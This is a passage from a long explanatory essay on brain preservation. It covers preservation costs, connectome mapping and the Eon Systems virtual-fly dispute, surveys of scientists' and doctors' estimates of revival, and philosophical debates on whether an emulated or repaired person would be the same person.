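Few people are in cryonic storage. According to Nautilus' *Can the brain survive cryonic sleep*, hundreds of brains are stored this way in the United States alone.

Alcor, founded in 1972 and now based in Arizona, is the largest of the established cryonics organisations. It has long charged around $200,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head alone, and many members pay through life insurance. In 2022 the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged about $30,000 for people living nearby. A provider in Oregon charged about $28,000 for a procedure similar to aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, and about $1,000 to store a fixed brain in fluid. Families had to pay separately for someone to remove and fix the brain. Nectome is selling preservations in advance, although it has not yet published results showing a human brain preserved well enough to trace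 its neural connections.

These prices have to cover storage until someone develops a way to revive people, which might take decades or centuries. The California society that preserved Bedford relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration. Most stopped after a year or two, the society collapsed, and everyone it had preserved except Bedford thawed. Alcor and its successors learned from this to charge upfront, invest the money and pay for storage from the returns.

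A fixed brain would also be safer if such an arrangement failed temporarily. Judging by the rat brain in the oven, it could spend a week at room temperature with little visible harm, giving its keepers time to move it or repair the freezer. A vitrified brain without fixative would start to decay as soon as it warmed up.

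## How likely it is that preserved people could be revived

Keeping a brain intact helps the person who died only if someone can later revive them, which nobody can do yet. German and colleagues report that supporters hope to revive people through emulation or by repairing the original brain, perhaps with machines the size of molecules.

### Repairing a brain or scanning it

To revive someone whose brain was vitrified without chemical fixation, doctors would have to rewarm the brain evenly enough to avoid ice and cracks, wash out the cryoprotectant and reverse the damage from the time without oxygen. They would also have to cure whatever killed the patient and, if only the head was stored, provide a body. Much of this work might have to happen while the brain was still very cold, before decay set in.

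Fixation makes repair much harder. The proteins in a vitrified cell have stopped moving but are largely unchanged, which is why a vitrified roundworm can revive when warmed. Aldehyde links proteins together, which turns the tissue into a gel. Enzymes stop working, the channels that let neurons fire can't open, and the electrical and chemical gradients that drive the firing run down. A repair machine would have to break a vast number of these links without damaging the original bonds, return each protein to its former shape and then restore the gradients in every cell.

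Fixation is only the first step towards emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fix a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. To turn this map into an emulation, researchers would have to give each neuron and synapse the right electrical behaviour and connect the model to a real or simulated body.

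Slicing destroys the brain, so if the images lacked something essential, nobody could recover it. Anyone looking after preserved brains therefore has good reason to wait to slice them until the method has worked repeatedly on animals.

The preservation method also affects how a person could be revived. Someone who chooses fixation is relying almost entirely on emulation. Vitrification without fixation leaves both emulation and biological revival open in principle, but so far it has shrunk large brains too much for anyone to trace their wiring.

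### Mapping a whole brain

According to Jain and Lichtman (2026), the human brain has trillions of synapses, and each neuron may connect to thousands of others, often far away. Neuroscientists call a complete map of these connections a connectome. The table shows the state of connectome mapping in late 2025, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped |
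|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | The whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different worms |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain, with over 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, only partly checked by people |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 of about 16,000 neurons fully checked |

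The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and the human sample is less than a millionth of a person's. Princeton University (2025) reports that scientists have used the mouse data to build a "digital twin", a model for exploring ideas before testing them in the laboratory. The model is useful for studying how the cortex works, but it is far from simulating a whole mouse with its memories.

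Estimates of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain vary widely. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Wellcome recommended aiming for a complete map within 10 to 15 years.

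Much cheaper methods may be coming. E11 Bio (2024) is developing one that labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so that software can tell which fragments belong together. It says this could address 95% of current costs. The think tank IFP forecasts that a whole mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that newer AI software already makes at least ten times fewer of the most important tracing errors, which lowers the cost of checking to about that of imaging. Based on Wellcome's imaging figures, imaging and checking together would then cost $400–600 million.

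If cost rose in proportion to weight, scanning one person would cost about 3,000 times as much as scanning a mouse, or about $90 billion even at IFP's price. That would have to fall another millionfold to reach $90,000, roughly what Alcor has charged to preserve a head. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae, a 165-fold drop in around four decades. Reviving ordinary people by emulation therefore depends on costs falling much faster, and supporters expect AI to make that happen.

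Running the model may be easier than making it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of the largest AI chips of 2025. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need between 4,500 and 9,000 such chips. AI companies already run far more chips than that, but passing signals between them quickly enough would be difficult, and a more detailed model would need more memory.

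### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and eating, beside a flickering picture of its brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Uploading is a popular word for emulating a particular animal or person, so his post implied that the company had already done for a fly what preserved people hoped would be done for them.

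The brain model came from work that Philip Shiu, who is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, published with colleagues in 2024. They modeled each neuron in a fly's connectome as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. They tuned a single number, the overall strength of all the synapses, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then checked 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and 91% were right.

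Eon connected this model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post written soon after the video appeared, explains what happens when, for example, the virtual fly steps on sugar. The contact activates taste neurons in the brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon picked by hand and converts it into a command such as "walk forward" or "feed". The body's developers had already programmed or trained it to walk and feed. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, all missing from Eon's fly, do much of the work of producing these movements.

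The critics point out that a short script making the body groom when dusty, feed when it touches sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The video is therefore poor evidence that the brain model works. Eon Systems itself calls the project "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading, but by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload two years earlier.

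Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who judged the brain preservation prizes and advises Eon. He had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests.

Shiu's results are more encouraging than the video, because they show that wiring alone can predict a good deal of behaviour. But feeding and grooming are instincts, which flies share. Reviving a person would require reproducing what makes their brain different from everyone else's. A better test would be to teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain and see whether its emulation avoided the smell while emulations of untrained flies did not.

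### What a static map leaves out

Researchers published the first map of the roundworm's 300 neurons in 1986, and four decades later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. One reason is that signals don't always follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which scientists stimulated individual neurons in worms' heads with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

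Electron microscope images show little about those chemicals, or about which receptors and ion channels a neuron has. A single snapshot also doesn't show the rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken, and without those rules an emulated person might remember the past but learn nothing new. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and can label particular proteins at the same time.

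Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but they lag far behind the maps. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and 1% in mice. Most of these recordings also miss individual electrical spikes. A complete recording of a human brain is not foreseeable.

This matters less if the missing facts are the same for everyone. If a certain type of neuron responds to its inputs in much the same way in all people, scientists can study it in other brains and apply what they learn to a preserved one. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger ones. Only what differs from person to person has to survive in the preserved brain. If part of a memory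 depends on something that varies between people and that no scan can detect, general rules won't recover that part.

### What neuroscientists and doctors think

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). They recruited 33 specialists in how brains store memories and 279 people named in the booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. They asked how likely it was that a brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories", assuming that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had gone well and that the brain could stay preserved indefinitely.

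The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered near 10% and near 75%, so the median doesn't represent a typical opinion well. Respondents also estimated the probability that someone could, in theory, build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory using recordings only from other members of its species. The median was 40%. It rose to 62% when respondents could assume recordings from the same animal before it died, which suggests that many of them worry about individual differences that a static map would miss.

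These answers concern what a preserved brain contains and give little indication of how soon anyone could use it. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. The human date was very uncertain, with a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. Respondents were not required to assume superintelligence, which would presumably bring all these dates forward.

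Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the invited conference group replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for cryonics probably didn't affect who replied. The specialists' median estimate was 30%, against 50% for the others, though there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that preservation could help to abolish death.

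The same team surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for medical professionals, and reported the results in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). The central question described an elderly patient who is preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies show that the brain is intact down to its synapses and the distribution of key molecules. Doctors estimated how likely it was that much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality remained, so that some future technology, however far off, might bring the patient back.

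The doctors' median estimate was 25.5%, and the medians for different specialties ranged from about 20% to 30%. When asked how plausible some form of revival was, 28% found it plausible and 47% implausible. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because the evidence persuaded them or because those who already liked the idea were more likely to have read about it.

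The scenario assumed much better preservation than anyone has yet achieved with a whole human brain. Most doctors are also not experts on memory. Their answers are better evidence of how the profession regards preservation than of whether it works.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the doctors' answer of 25.5% with the 22% of people who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation outside a hospital, though they acknowledge that the two figures involve different kinds of uncertainty. Resuscitation is known to save some patients and not others, whereas preservation fails for everyone if it destroys the information that makes up memories. So the doctors' answer doesn't mean that about one preserved person in four would wake up.

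### The case for doubt

The most common objection among neuroscientists is that a brain is more than its structure. When asked what a scientist would need besides a static snapshot to read a memory, 46.5% of those surveyed chose recordings of changing brain activity. Supporters of preservation reply that patients keep their memories after operations in which brain activity stops. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, adds that slices of rabbit brain have kept signs of long-term memory after cryopreservation.

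This is a good reply to anyone who thinks memories need continuous activity. It doesn't settle whether a scan would capture them, because the surgical patients wake up with all their molecules in place, including any that a microscope would miss. The evidence that worms keep memories through vitrification is thin. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), which shares an author with the worm study, notes that nobody has independently replicated that study.

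A more specific objection concerns cold. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that the tiny spines that carry many of the synapses on hippocampal neurons disappear when the neurons get cold and return in the same places when they warm up. Something other than the spines must therefore record where they belong. This is mainly a problem for vitrification without fixation, since aldehyde locks the spines in place before deep cooling begins. But it shows that a map of visible synapses may not contain everything the brain uses to keep its wiring.

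Supporters also argue that brains store information redundantly, so a powerful AI could infer the damaged parts from what remains. It could plausibly repair a broken branch of a neuron if both ends were still visible. But if every trace of a memory were gone, the AI could only invent something that fitted, and the revived person might not be able to tell that the memory was invented.

No preserved mammal could be revived today even if preservation kept the necessary information, so the lack of revivals so far, which sceptics sometimes cite, is not evidence that the information is lost. A much fairer test would be to try to decode a learned memory from a preserved animal's brain. Repeated failure with good scans would count heavily against preservation.

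### The chain of conditions

Even if good preservation keeps a person's memories, other things must also go right for that person to be revived. The table gives a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate for someone who arranges preservation before a planned death. The first row uses the two peaks in the neuroscientists' answers, though these were about recovering only some memories. The other figures are illustrations and don't come from any study.

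| Condition | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal preservation keeps enough information | 10% | 75% |
| This person's preservation comes close to the ideal | 20% | 80% |
| The brain stays safe until revival is possible | 50% | 90% |
| Someone develops the technology | 50% | 90% |
| Someone is willing and able to revive this person | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 0.25% | 44% |

Each row assumes that the conditions above it hold, so the overall chance is the product of all five. The high estimate is about 175 times the low one, and most of the gap comes from the first two rows. For someone who dies suddenly with no team nearby, the second figure would be close to zero.

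The second condition could improve if the law changed. Among the American doctors, 71% would allow a dying patient to receive heparin solely to improve preservation, and 12% would not. For patients choosing assisted death, 44% favoured starting the procedure after the patient is unconscious but before the heart stops, and 29% opposed it.

Even if revival becomes possible, someone must be willing to do it. By then, the relatives of preserved people may be dead, and the law may not recognise preserved people as having any claim to revival. If each revival costs billions, future people may also have better uses for the money. If revival becomes cheap, though, one organisation that takes its promises seriously would be enough, and some people might also do it out of curiosity about the past.

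The conditions also depend on each other, which the table doesn't show. An AI able to cure ageing would probably bring revival technology sooner, so brains would spend less time in storage. It might also make society rich enough to revive people at little cost.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI brings such cures. If it does, the last three conditions might have chances of 90%, 90% and 80%, or 65% for all three together. If it doesn't, they might have chances of 30%, 20% and 50%, or 3% together. The overall chance is then the average of 65% and 3%, or 34%. Averaging each condition's two chances before multiplying would give only 21%.

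Better AI wouldn't help if preservation had already lost the information needed for revival. If there is a 20% chance that this person's brain still holds enough of that information, the chance of revival is about 7% overall, but 13% if AI succeeds. The 13% is the relevant figure for judging a slowdown, because people who die early forfeit a cure only if AI eventually produces one.

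## Whether a person revived by repair or emulation is the same person

Suppose a team had been at Ruth's bedside when her heart stopped and had preserved her brain well. Thirty years after the cure for ageing arrives, a company scans the brain and starts an emulation. The woman who wakes up remembers Ruth's childhood, asks after Ruth's grandchildren and can expect to live for centuries. If she is Ruth, preservation meant that Ruth's longer life was postponed rather than lost. If she is someone new who has Ruth's memories, Ruth died at 80 and forfeited the cure, just as she would have without preservation.

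On the total view, the new woman's centuries would still count as much as Ruth's would have. But a total utilitarian would have no reason to prefer an emulation of Ruth to some other happy mind that cost less to make. A presentist would give the emulation's life no weight. So if the emulation isn't Ruth, preservation does nothing for people who die during a slowdown.

### What it takes to be Ruth

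The main theories of personal identity disagree about four cases. In each, the technology works, and whoever wakes up has Ruth's memories and character.

- Doctors repair Ruth's original brain after decades in storage and wake her.
- Doctors repair her brain, then replace its neurons one at a time with artificial devices that do the same job, until no original neuron is left.
- Technicians slice up her brain, scan the slices and run one emulation.
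- Technicians run two emulations from the same scan at once.

Olson argues in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that people probably cannot move into computers. He is best known for the view that each of us is a living animal and lasts only as long as that animal's biological life. Reading information out of an animal's brain does not move the animal into a computer, so on this view no emulation could be Ruth. If a provider had stored her whole body and doctors restarted it, she would plausibly be the same animal, just as a roundworm is the same worm after scientists vitrify and warm it.

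It is harder to say whether Ruth would survive if only her head were stored. Olson has argued elsewhere that moving someone's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into a new body would leave the person behind, so a repaired head on a new body might not be Ruth either. But on this view she might survive having her brain gradually replaced with an artificial one, because her heart, lungs and skin would go on living around it.

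Many people would say instead that a person goes wherever her brain goes. McMahan defends a theory of this kind. On this theory, Ruth survives if her stored head is revived with a new body. Her brain would be inactive for decades, but surgeons sometimes cool heart patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and nobody thinks a stranger wakes up after the operation. An emulation would have a different brain or none, so on this theory it wouldn't be Ruth. The theory is least clear about gradually replacing her brain with silicon. A brain remains the same brain while its molecules are constantly replaced, but natural replacement never involves silicon.

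On psychological theories, Ruth is whoever has a mental life that continues hers in the right way. These theories can't require a person to remember their whole past, because people forget. In the 18th century Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers his first campaign as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he received as a boy, which the young officer remembered. Later versions therefore require only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. An emulation could continue this chain, which according to Olson is why people who hope to be emulated think they would survive.

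Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely, provided it is close enough. On this view, if technicians destroy Ruth's brain while scanning it, the emulation is Ruth because it is her closest continuer. If they made two equally good emulations, neither would be Ruth, because neither would be closer than the other. And if a future scanner left her frozen brain intact, an emulation could live for 20 years as the only person with Ruth's memories before doctors repaired the brain and produced a closer candidate. Whether the emulation was Ruth would then depend on whether doctors repaired the brain, even if the repair had no effect on the emulation.

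### Two arguments that cannot both be right

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out an argument for survival and one against it. In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the case against starts with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Dave walks out of the clinic as BioDave, and a computer starts running DigiDave. BioDave keeps the house and the friends, and it is natural to say that this is because he is Dave. The argument is then short:

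1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So nobody survives a destructive scan.

DigiDave may think and feel exactly as Dave did, but that doesn't show that he is Dave. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself would have the same kind of conscious states, yet someone who killed Chalmers and spared the twin would still have killed him.

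The case for survival starts with a thought experiment in which, each month for 100 months, doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that work in exactly the same way.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before.
2. So the Dave with a wholly artificial brain is the original Dave.
3. It makes no difference in principle whether the surgery takes years, hours or seconds.
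4. So Dave would also survive if the doctors replaced his whole brain at once, as a destructive scan does.

If someone rejects the first step, the same argument can be made with single neurons, and they must eventually say that losing one neuron can kill a person. Chalmers thinks opponents do better to attack the third step by arguing that the intermediate stages matter. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, most people call the result the same ship, even if the work takes only days, but a matching ship built from scratch is a new one.

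Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one. He is much more confident that a person would survive having her neurons replaced gradually. He also thinks it natural to regard someone whose brain has been repaired as waking from a long coma, after which she could undergo gradual replacement. Repair is therefore the safest way to revive Ruth.

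But because fixation makes repair much harder, someone arranging preservation may have to choose between preserving her brain's wiring and keeping open the option of repair, about which philosophers have fewer doubts.

Repair and copying also differ by degree. A machine repairing a badly damaged brain might replace 5% of the brain's molecules, 60%, or nearly all of them. Parfit imagined a similar range of cases, from one in which a person keeps all her cells to one in which she keeps none. He concluded that in the middle cases there may be no answer to whether the result is the same person, even for someone who knows exactly which cells were replaced.

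### Speed and distance

The philosopher Susan Schneider is sceptical, though she calls herself a transhumanist, someone who hopes to use technology to free people from ageing and other limits of human biology. In Nautilus she writes that many transhumanists hold a view called patternism, on which the mind is a program that the brain runs. She warns that people who enhance themselves may end their own lives without knowing it.

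She and Joseph Corabi have also asked how a person could get from the brain to the computer. The person would have to move there instantly, without passing through the space between, which they call "oddly discontinuous". They are pessimistic about gradual replacement as well, because they think it raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, agree that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either both preserve the person or both fail to, but they use the point to defend scanning. Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation and Koene founded Carboncopies, so both have a stake in the answer. They compare three ways of producing the same artificial brain, atom for atom: replacing the neurons slowly, replacing them all at once inside the skull, and scanning the brain and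 building the new one elsewhere.

Building the new brain elsewhere differs only in distance from replacing every neuron at once in place. Even a device that takes over from a neuron inside the skull sits 10 to 100 microns away from it, so the neuron's function still moves across a gap. Over 86 billion neurons, those moves add up to about 860 to 8,600 kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why a person should survive those moves but not one of three metres across an operating theatre.

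Replacing all of a brain's neurons at once differs from replacing them gradually only in speed. Even gradual replacement is fast, since finishing in 100 days means replacing some 10,000 neurons every second. If speed or distance mattered, there would have to be either a sharp limit beyond which the patient died, or a zone in which she was, say, 70% herself and 30% somebody new. People who make this argument find both absurd, particularly because no measurement of the finished brain could show which had happened.

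This is a good argument against trusting a slow procedure just because it feels gentler. But Wiley and Koene's comparison leaves open whether people survive any of the three. It also depends heavily on the finished brains being identical. In Olson's example, a Rosetta Stone carved today could match the original atom for atom, but it would still be a replica because it lacks the original's history. If history matters in the same way for people, two identical brains can belong to different people.

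Wiley and Koene think a mind, unlike a stone, has no location and is merely run by a brain, so it is a mistake to ask how it crossed the room. On this view Ruth is like a novel, which survives the burning of the manuscript as long as there is another copy. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, says emulation keeps the type (the novel) but not the token (the particular copy that burned). He thinks the loss of the token may be worth accepting. That depends on what Ruth wanted. The type is enough if she wanted there to be someone with her memories and her sense of humour, but it may not be if she wanted to wake up herself.

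Advocates often reply that everyone is already being copied. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* points out that the body constantly makes imperfect copies of its own molecules, and that a cochlear implant already does part of a deaf person's hearing. Both examples involve small changes to a brain that keeps working, so they support gradual replacement much better than they support scanning.

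### The copying problem

Computers make copying cheap, and a company that could run one emulation of Ruth could as easily run two. Olson uses this to argue that even one would not be her. In outline:

1. Both emulations got their memories from Ruth in the same way, so if one of them is Ruth, both are.
2. If both are Ruth, they are the same person as each other, because two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other.
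3. They are not the same person. One can be asleep in Oslo while the other is shopping in Lima.
4. So neither is Ruth.
5. Running a single emulation involves exactly the same process, so a single emulation is not Ruth either.

The usual response is to reject the last step by adding a condition to the psychological theory, that the chain must not branch. A single emulation would then be Ruth, but if there were two, both would be new people. Olson calls this arbitrary, since the second emulation has no effect on the first and yet stops it from being Ruth. If the company started one emulation in 2070 and a backup in 2080, the woman who had lived as Ruth for ten years would apparently stop being Ruth when the backup started, without noticing anything.

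The condition has worse results for the living. If someone harmlessly scanned a patient's brain and then ran the data, the patient would die, because two people would then be continuous with her. Olson adds that, for all anyone knows, Martians are copying his brain now, so he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence and a new man could finish it.

If Ruth's brain survives alongside an emulation of it, the person with the brain seems to be the original Ruth. The reason must be that a physical link to the past matters to identity, but an emulation lacks that link even when the brain is gone. Anyone who thinks Ruth could survive as an emulation without her brain therefore has to explain why the brain matters when both exist.

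In Olson's other example, two societies of Wittgenstein enthusiasts each have a scan of the philosopher's brain made shortly before he died in 1951. The British want to question a replica about his work and spare the man himself the ordeal. The Austrians want the man himself, to attract tourists. If emulation can bring a person back, both should be able to get what they want, but the Austrians could do nothing differently from the British. A defender of emulation seems able to answer this only by denying that there was ever a difference between Wittgenstein and a good enough replica made from his brain.

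### What matters in survival

Parfit accepted that two copies of someone could not both be the same person as the original, but argued that this matters much less than people think.

In his best-known case, surgeons move the left half of a woman's brain into one healthy body and the right half into another, and either half could support her memories and character. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene note that doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived. If only the left transplant succeeded, the woman would likewise survive. If both succeeded, neither resulting woman could be identical to her, for Olson's reasons. But the woman with the left half is exactly as she would have been if the right transplant had failed. It is hard to believe that the success of the second transplant would be as bad for the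 patient as death.

Parfit concluded that people should care less about identity than about relation R, which is roughly that somebody in the future has a mental life that follows on from theirs. Ruth would have this relation to an emulation whether one or two were made. On Parfit's view, an emulation gives her everything worth wanting in survival, even in cases where the emulation is not Ruth.

This relation comes in degrees, like McMahan's time-relative interest. If preservation lost a third of Ruth's memories and dulled her personality, the revived woman would be less closely linked to her, and Ruth's loss would be partly a postponement and partly a forfeiture. If Ruth had instead lived to take the cure, then after a few centuries she might be less closely linked to her 80-year-old self than an emulation would be when it first ran.

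Parfit's reply complicates person-affecting views. If identity isn't what matters, those views presumably have to count benefits to anyone who stands in relation R to a person alive today, and there is no agreed way to do this when two emulations of the same person do. Counting both would imply that reviving Ruth as two emulations is twice as good for her as reviving her as one. Chalmers raises a similar difficulty about which of two survivors should own the original person's property.

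Michael Cerullo goes further than Parfit and holds that the original person continues in both copies, each with its own stream of consciousness. Wiley and Koene cite his work for the claim that copying does not threaten survival. A theory like this has to explain how one woman can be in Oslo and Lima at the same time. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that whenever a person is going to split, two people have shared one body all along. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* rejects this and treats the person as a type and each copy as a token of it, so that the two copies are one person in the way that two copies of a book are one novel.

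Critics of Cerullo reply that he gives too little reason to accept branching identity, and that it explains these cases no better than Parfit's view does. They seem to be right. Both views lead to the same decision about whether to pay for preservation, but only branching identity requires giving up the rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other.

Chalmers also considers the possibility that there is no deep fact about survival, only biological, causal and psychological links to later people. Even ordinary waking would then not be survival in a deep sense, and emulation would be only slightly worse. He isn't sure whether this is true. If there is a further fact about survival, he thinks it is unclear whether a person would survive a destructive scan, though an unbroken stream of consciousness would very probably be enough for survival. Ruth's stream would have been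 broken for decades, but deep anaesthesia also breaks a patient's stream, though only for hours.

### Whether anyone would be there

An emulation could behave exactly like Ruth and feel nothing. She would then have forfeited the cure under any theory of identity, and the extra centuries would bring no impersonal gain either, because nobody would be enjoying them.

Philosophers who hold biological theories of consciousness think that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists and again argues from gradual replacement. If each artificial neuron does exactly what the neuron it replaces did, the patient will go on behaving normally and saying that she is conscious. During the replacement, her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually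 or remain.

If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or a tiny part of one, could end it completely. If it faded gradually, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that she would still be conscious.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. They also walk into furniture, though, whereas Chalmers's patient would do everything a sighted person does. So his argument is fairly strong if the artificial parts match the originals. Emulations built from a static map of simplified neurons would match only roughly, and the argument doesn't establish how close a match is needed.

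The hardware an emulation runs on may also matter. According to integrated information theory, a well-known scientific theory of consciousness, a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly, because consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. Wiley and Koene's comparison uses a physical network of artificial neurons instead, which might avoid that objection. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that chips may be the wrong material for consciousness. She suspects researchers will eventually be able to find out, and has proposed two tests.

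Asking an emulation of Ruth whether it is conscious and whether it is Ruth won't settle either question. It would have her memories and habits of speech, so it would answer yes to both whether or not that was true.

### What philosophers and others think

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). About 1,000 answered a question on whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death.

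| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer. The result on uploading is surprising at first, because the psychological theory of identity was the most popular in the same survey, with 43.7%, against 19.1% for a biological theory and 14.9% for the view that identity is a further fact. One possible explanation is that many philosophers doubt that computers can be conscious, whereas a traveller who steps out of a teletransporter has a living brain. When the survey asked whether some future AI systems would be conscious, 39.2% said yes and 26.8% said no.

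Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, from 2009, 67% of those who supported a psychological theory thought the teletransporter was survival and 22% thought it was death. Among supporters of a biological theory, 70% thought it was death and 12% thought it was survival. So philosophers seem to disagree about these cases mostly because they disagree about the theories, which they have debated since Reid.

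A survey of philosophers measures only their opinions, and those who chose to answer the optional questions may not be typical. Still, someone who deferred to those who took a side would give an emulation of Ruth about one chance in three of being Ruth. If revival had to be by emulation, the 13% chance of revival if AI succeeds, from the earlier illustration, would become about a 4% chance that Ruth herself benefits.

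There is less evidence about everyone else. Kaj_Sotala (2018), in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, quotes the results of four studies with a total of 952 participants. People who cared a lot about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn uploading. People who feared death, and people who condemned suicide, were more accepting of it. The studies measured moral approval, not whether participants thought the uploaded person would be the same one. But people who condemn suicide would be unlikely to approve of a machine they thought killed its users, so many of them probably assumed that it didn't.

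Opinion may well shift if the technology ever works. Chalmers expects that once people have friends who have replaced part of their brains, the idea that those friends are dead will come to seem faintly ridiculous. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat identity as partly a social matter. On that approach, the case that Ruth had survived would be stronger if her grandchildren greeted the emulation as their grandmother, and weaker if she had outlived everyone she knew. Social acceptance would certainly settle who gets Ruth's pension, but it is much less plausible that it would determine whether Ruth wakes up.

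In the essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, people a century from now blame bad philosophy for the deaths of grandparents who refused to have their brains preserved. The essay is too confident, since most philosophers who take a side disagree with its view of identity. But it is right that doubts about identity are a weak reason for a dying person to refuse. If the revived person would be someone else, a healthy person who has her brain scanned and destroyed loses decades of life, while a patient whose heart has already stopped loses only the cost of the procedure and any weeks she gave up in order to die on schedule.

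A government might count on preservation to make up for the deaths during a slowdown. If an emulation then turned out not to be the same person, everyone who had relied on being emulated would have forfeited the cures.

The table shows what each account implies for the four cases, assuming that Ruth's brain kept her memories and that an emulation would be conscious. If emulations are not conscious, every entry in the last two columns is forfeiture.

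| Account | Original brain repaired | Neurons replaced gradually | One emulation, brain destroyed | Two emulations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism (Olson) | Postponement for a whole body, doubtful for a head | Postponement while the body lives | Forfeiture | Forfeiture |
| Same brain | Postponement | Disputed | Forfeiture | Forfeiture |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Postponement | Postponement | Postponement | Forfeiture |
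| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Postponement | Postponement | Postponement | Forfeiture, because they tie |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | Postponement | Postponement | Postponement | Postponement, in both |
| Relation R (Parfit) | Postponement | As good as postponement | As good as postponement | As good as postponement |

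## Whether someone rebuilt from records is the person who died

Suppose Ruth was cremated and her brain was not preserved. A superintelligent AI might still try to rebuild her from what she left behind, such as letters, photographs, medical files and her grandchildren's memories of her. This is **reconstruction**, which means using records, without the person's brain, to build a mind that resembles someone who has died. If the result could be Ruth, then even people who die suddenly, with no preservation team nearby, might still get the cure, though late.

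### What a reconstruction would use

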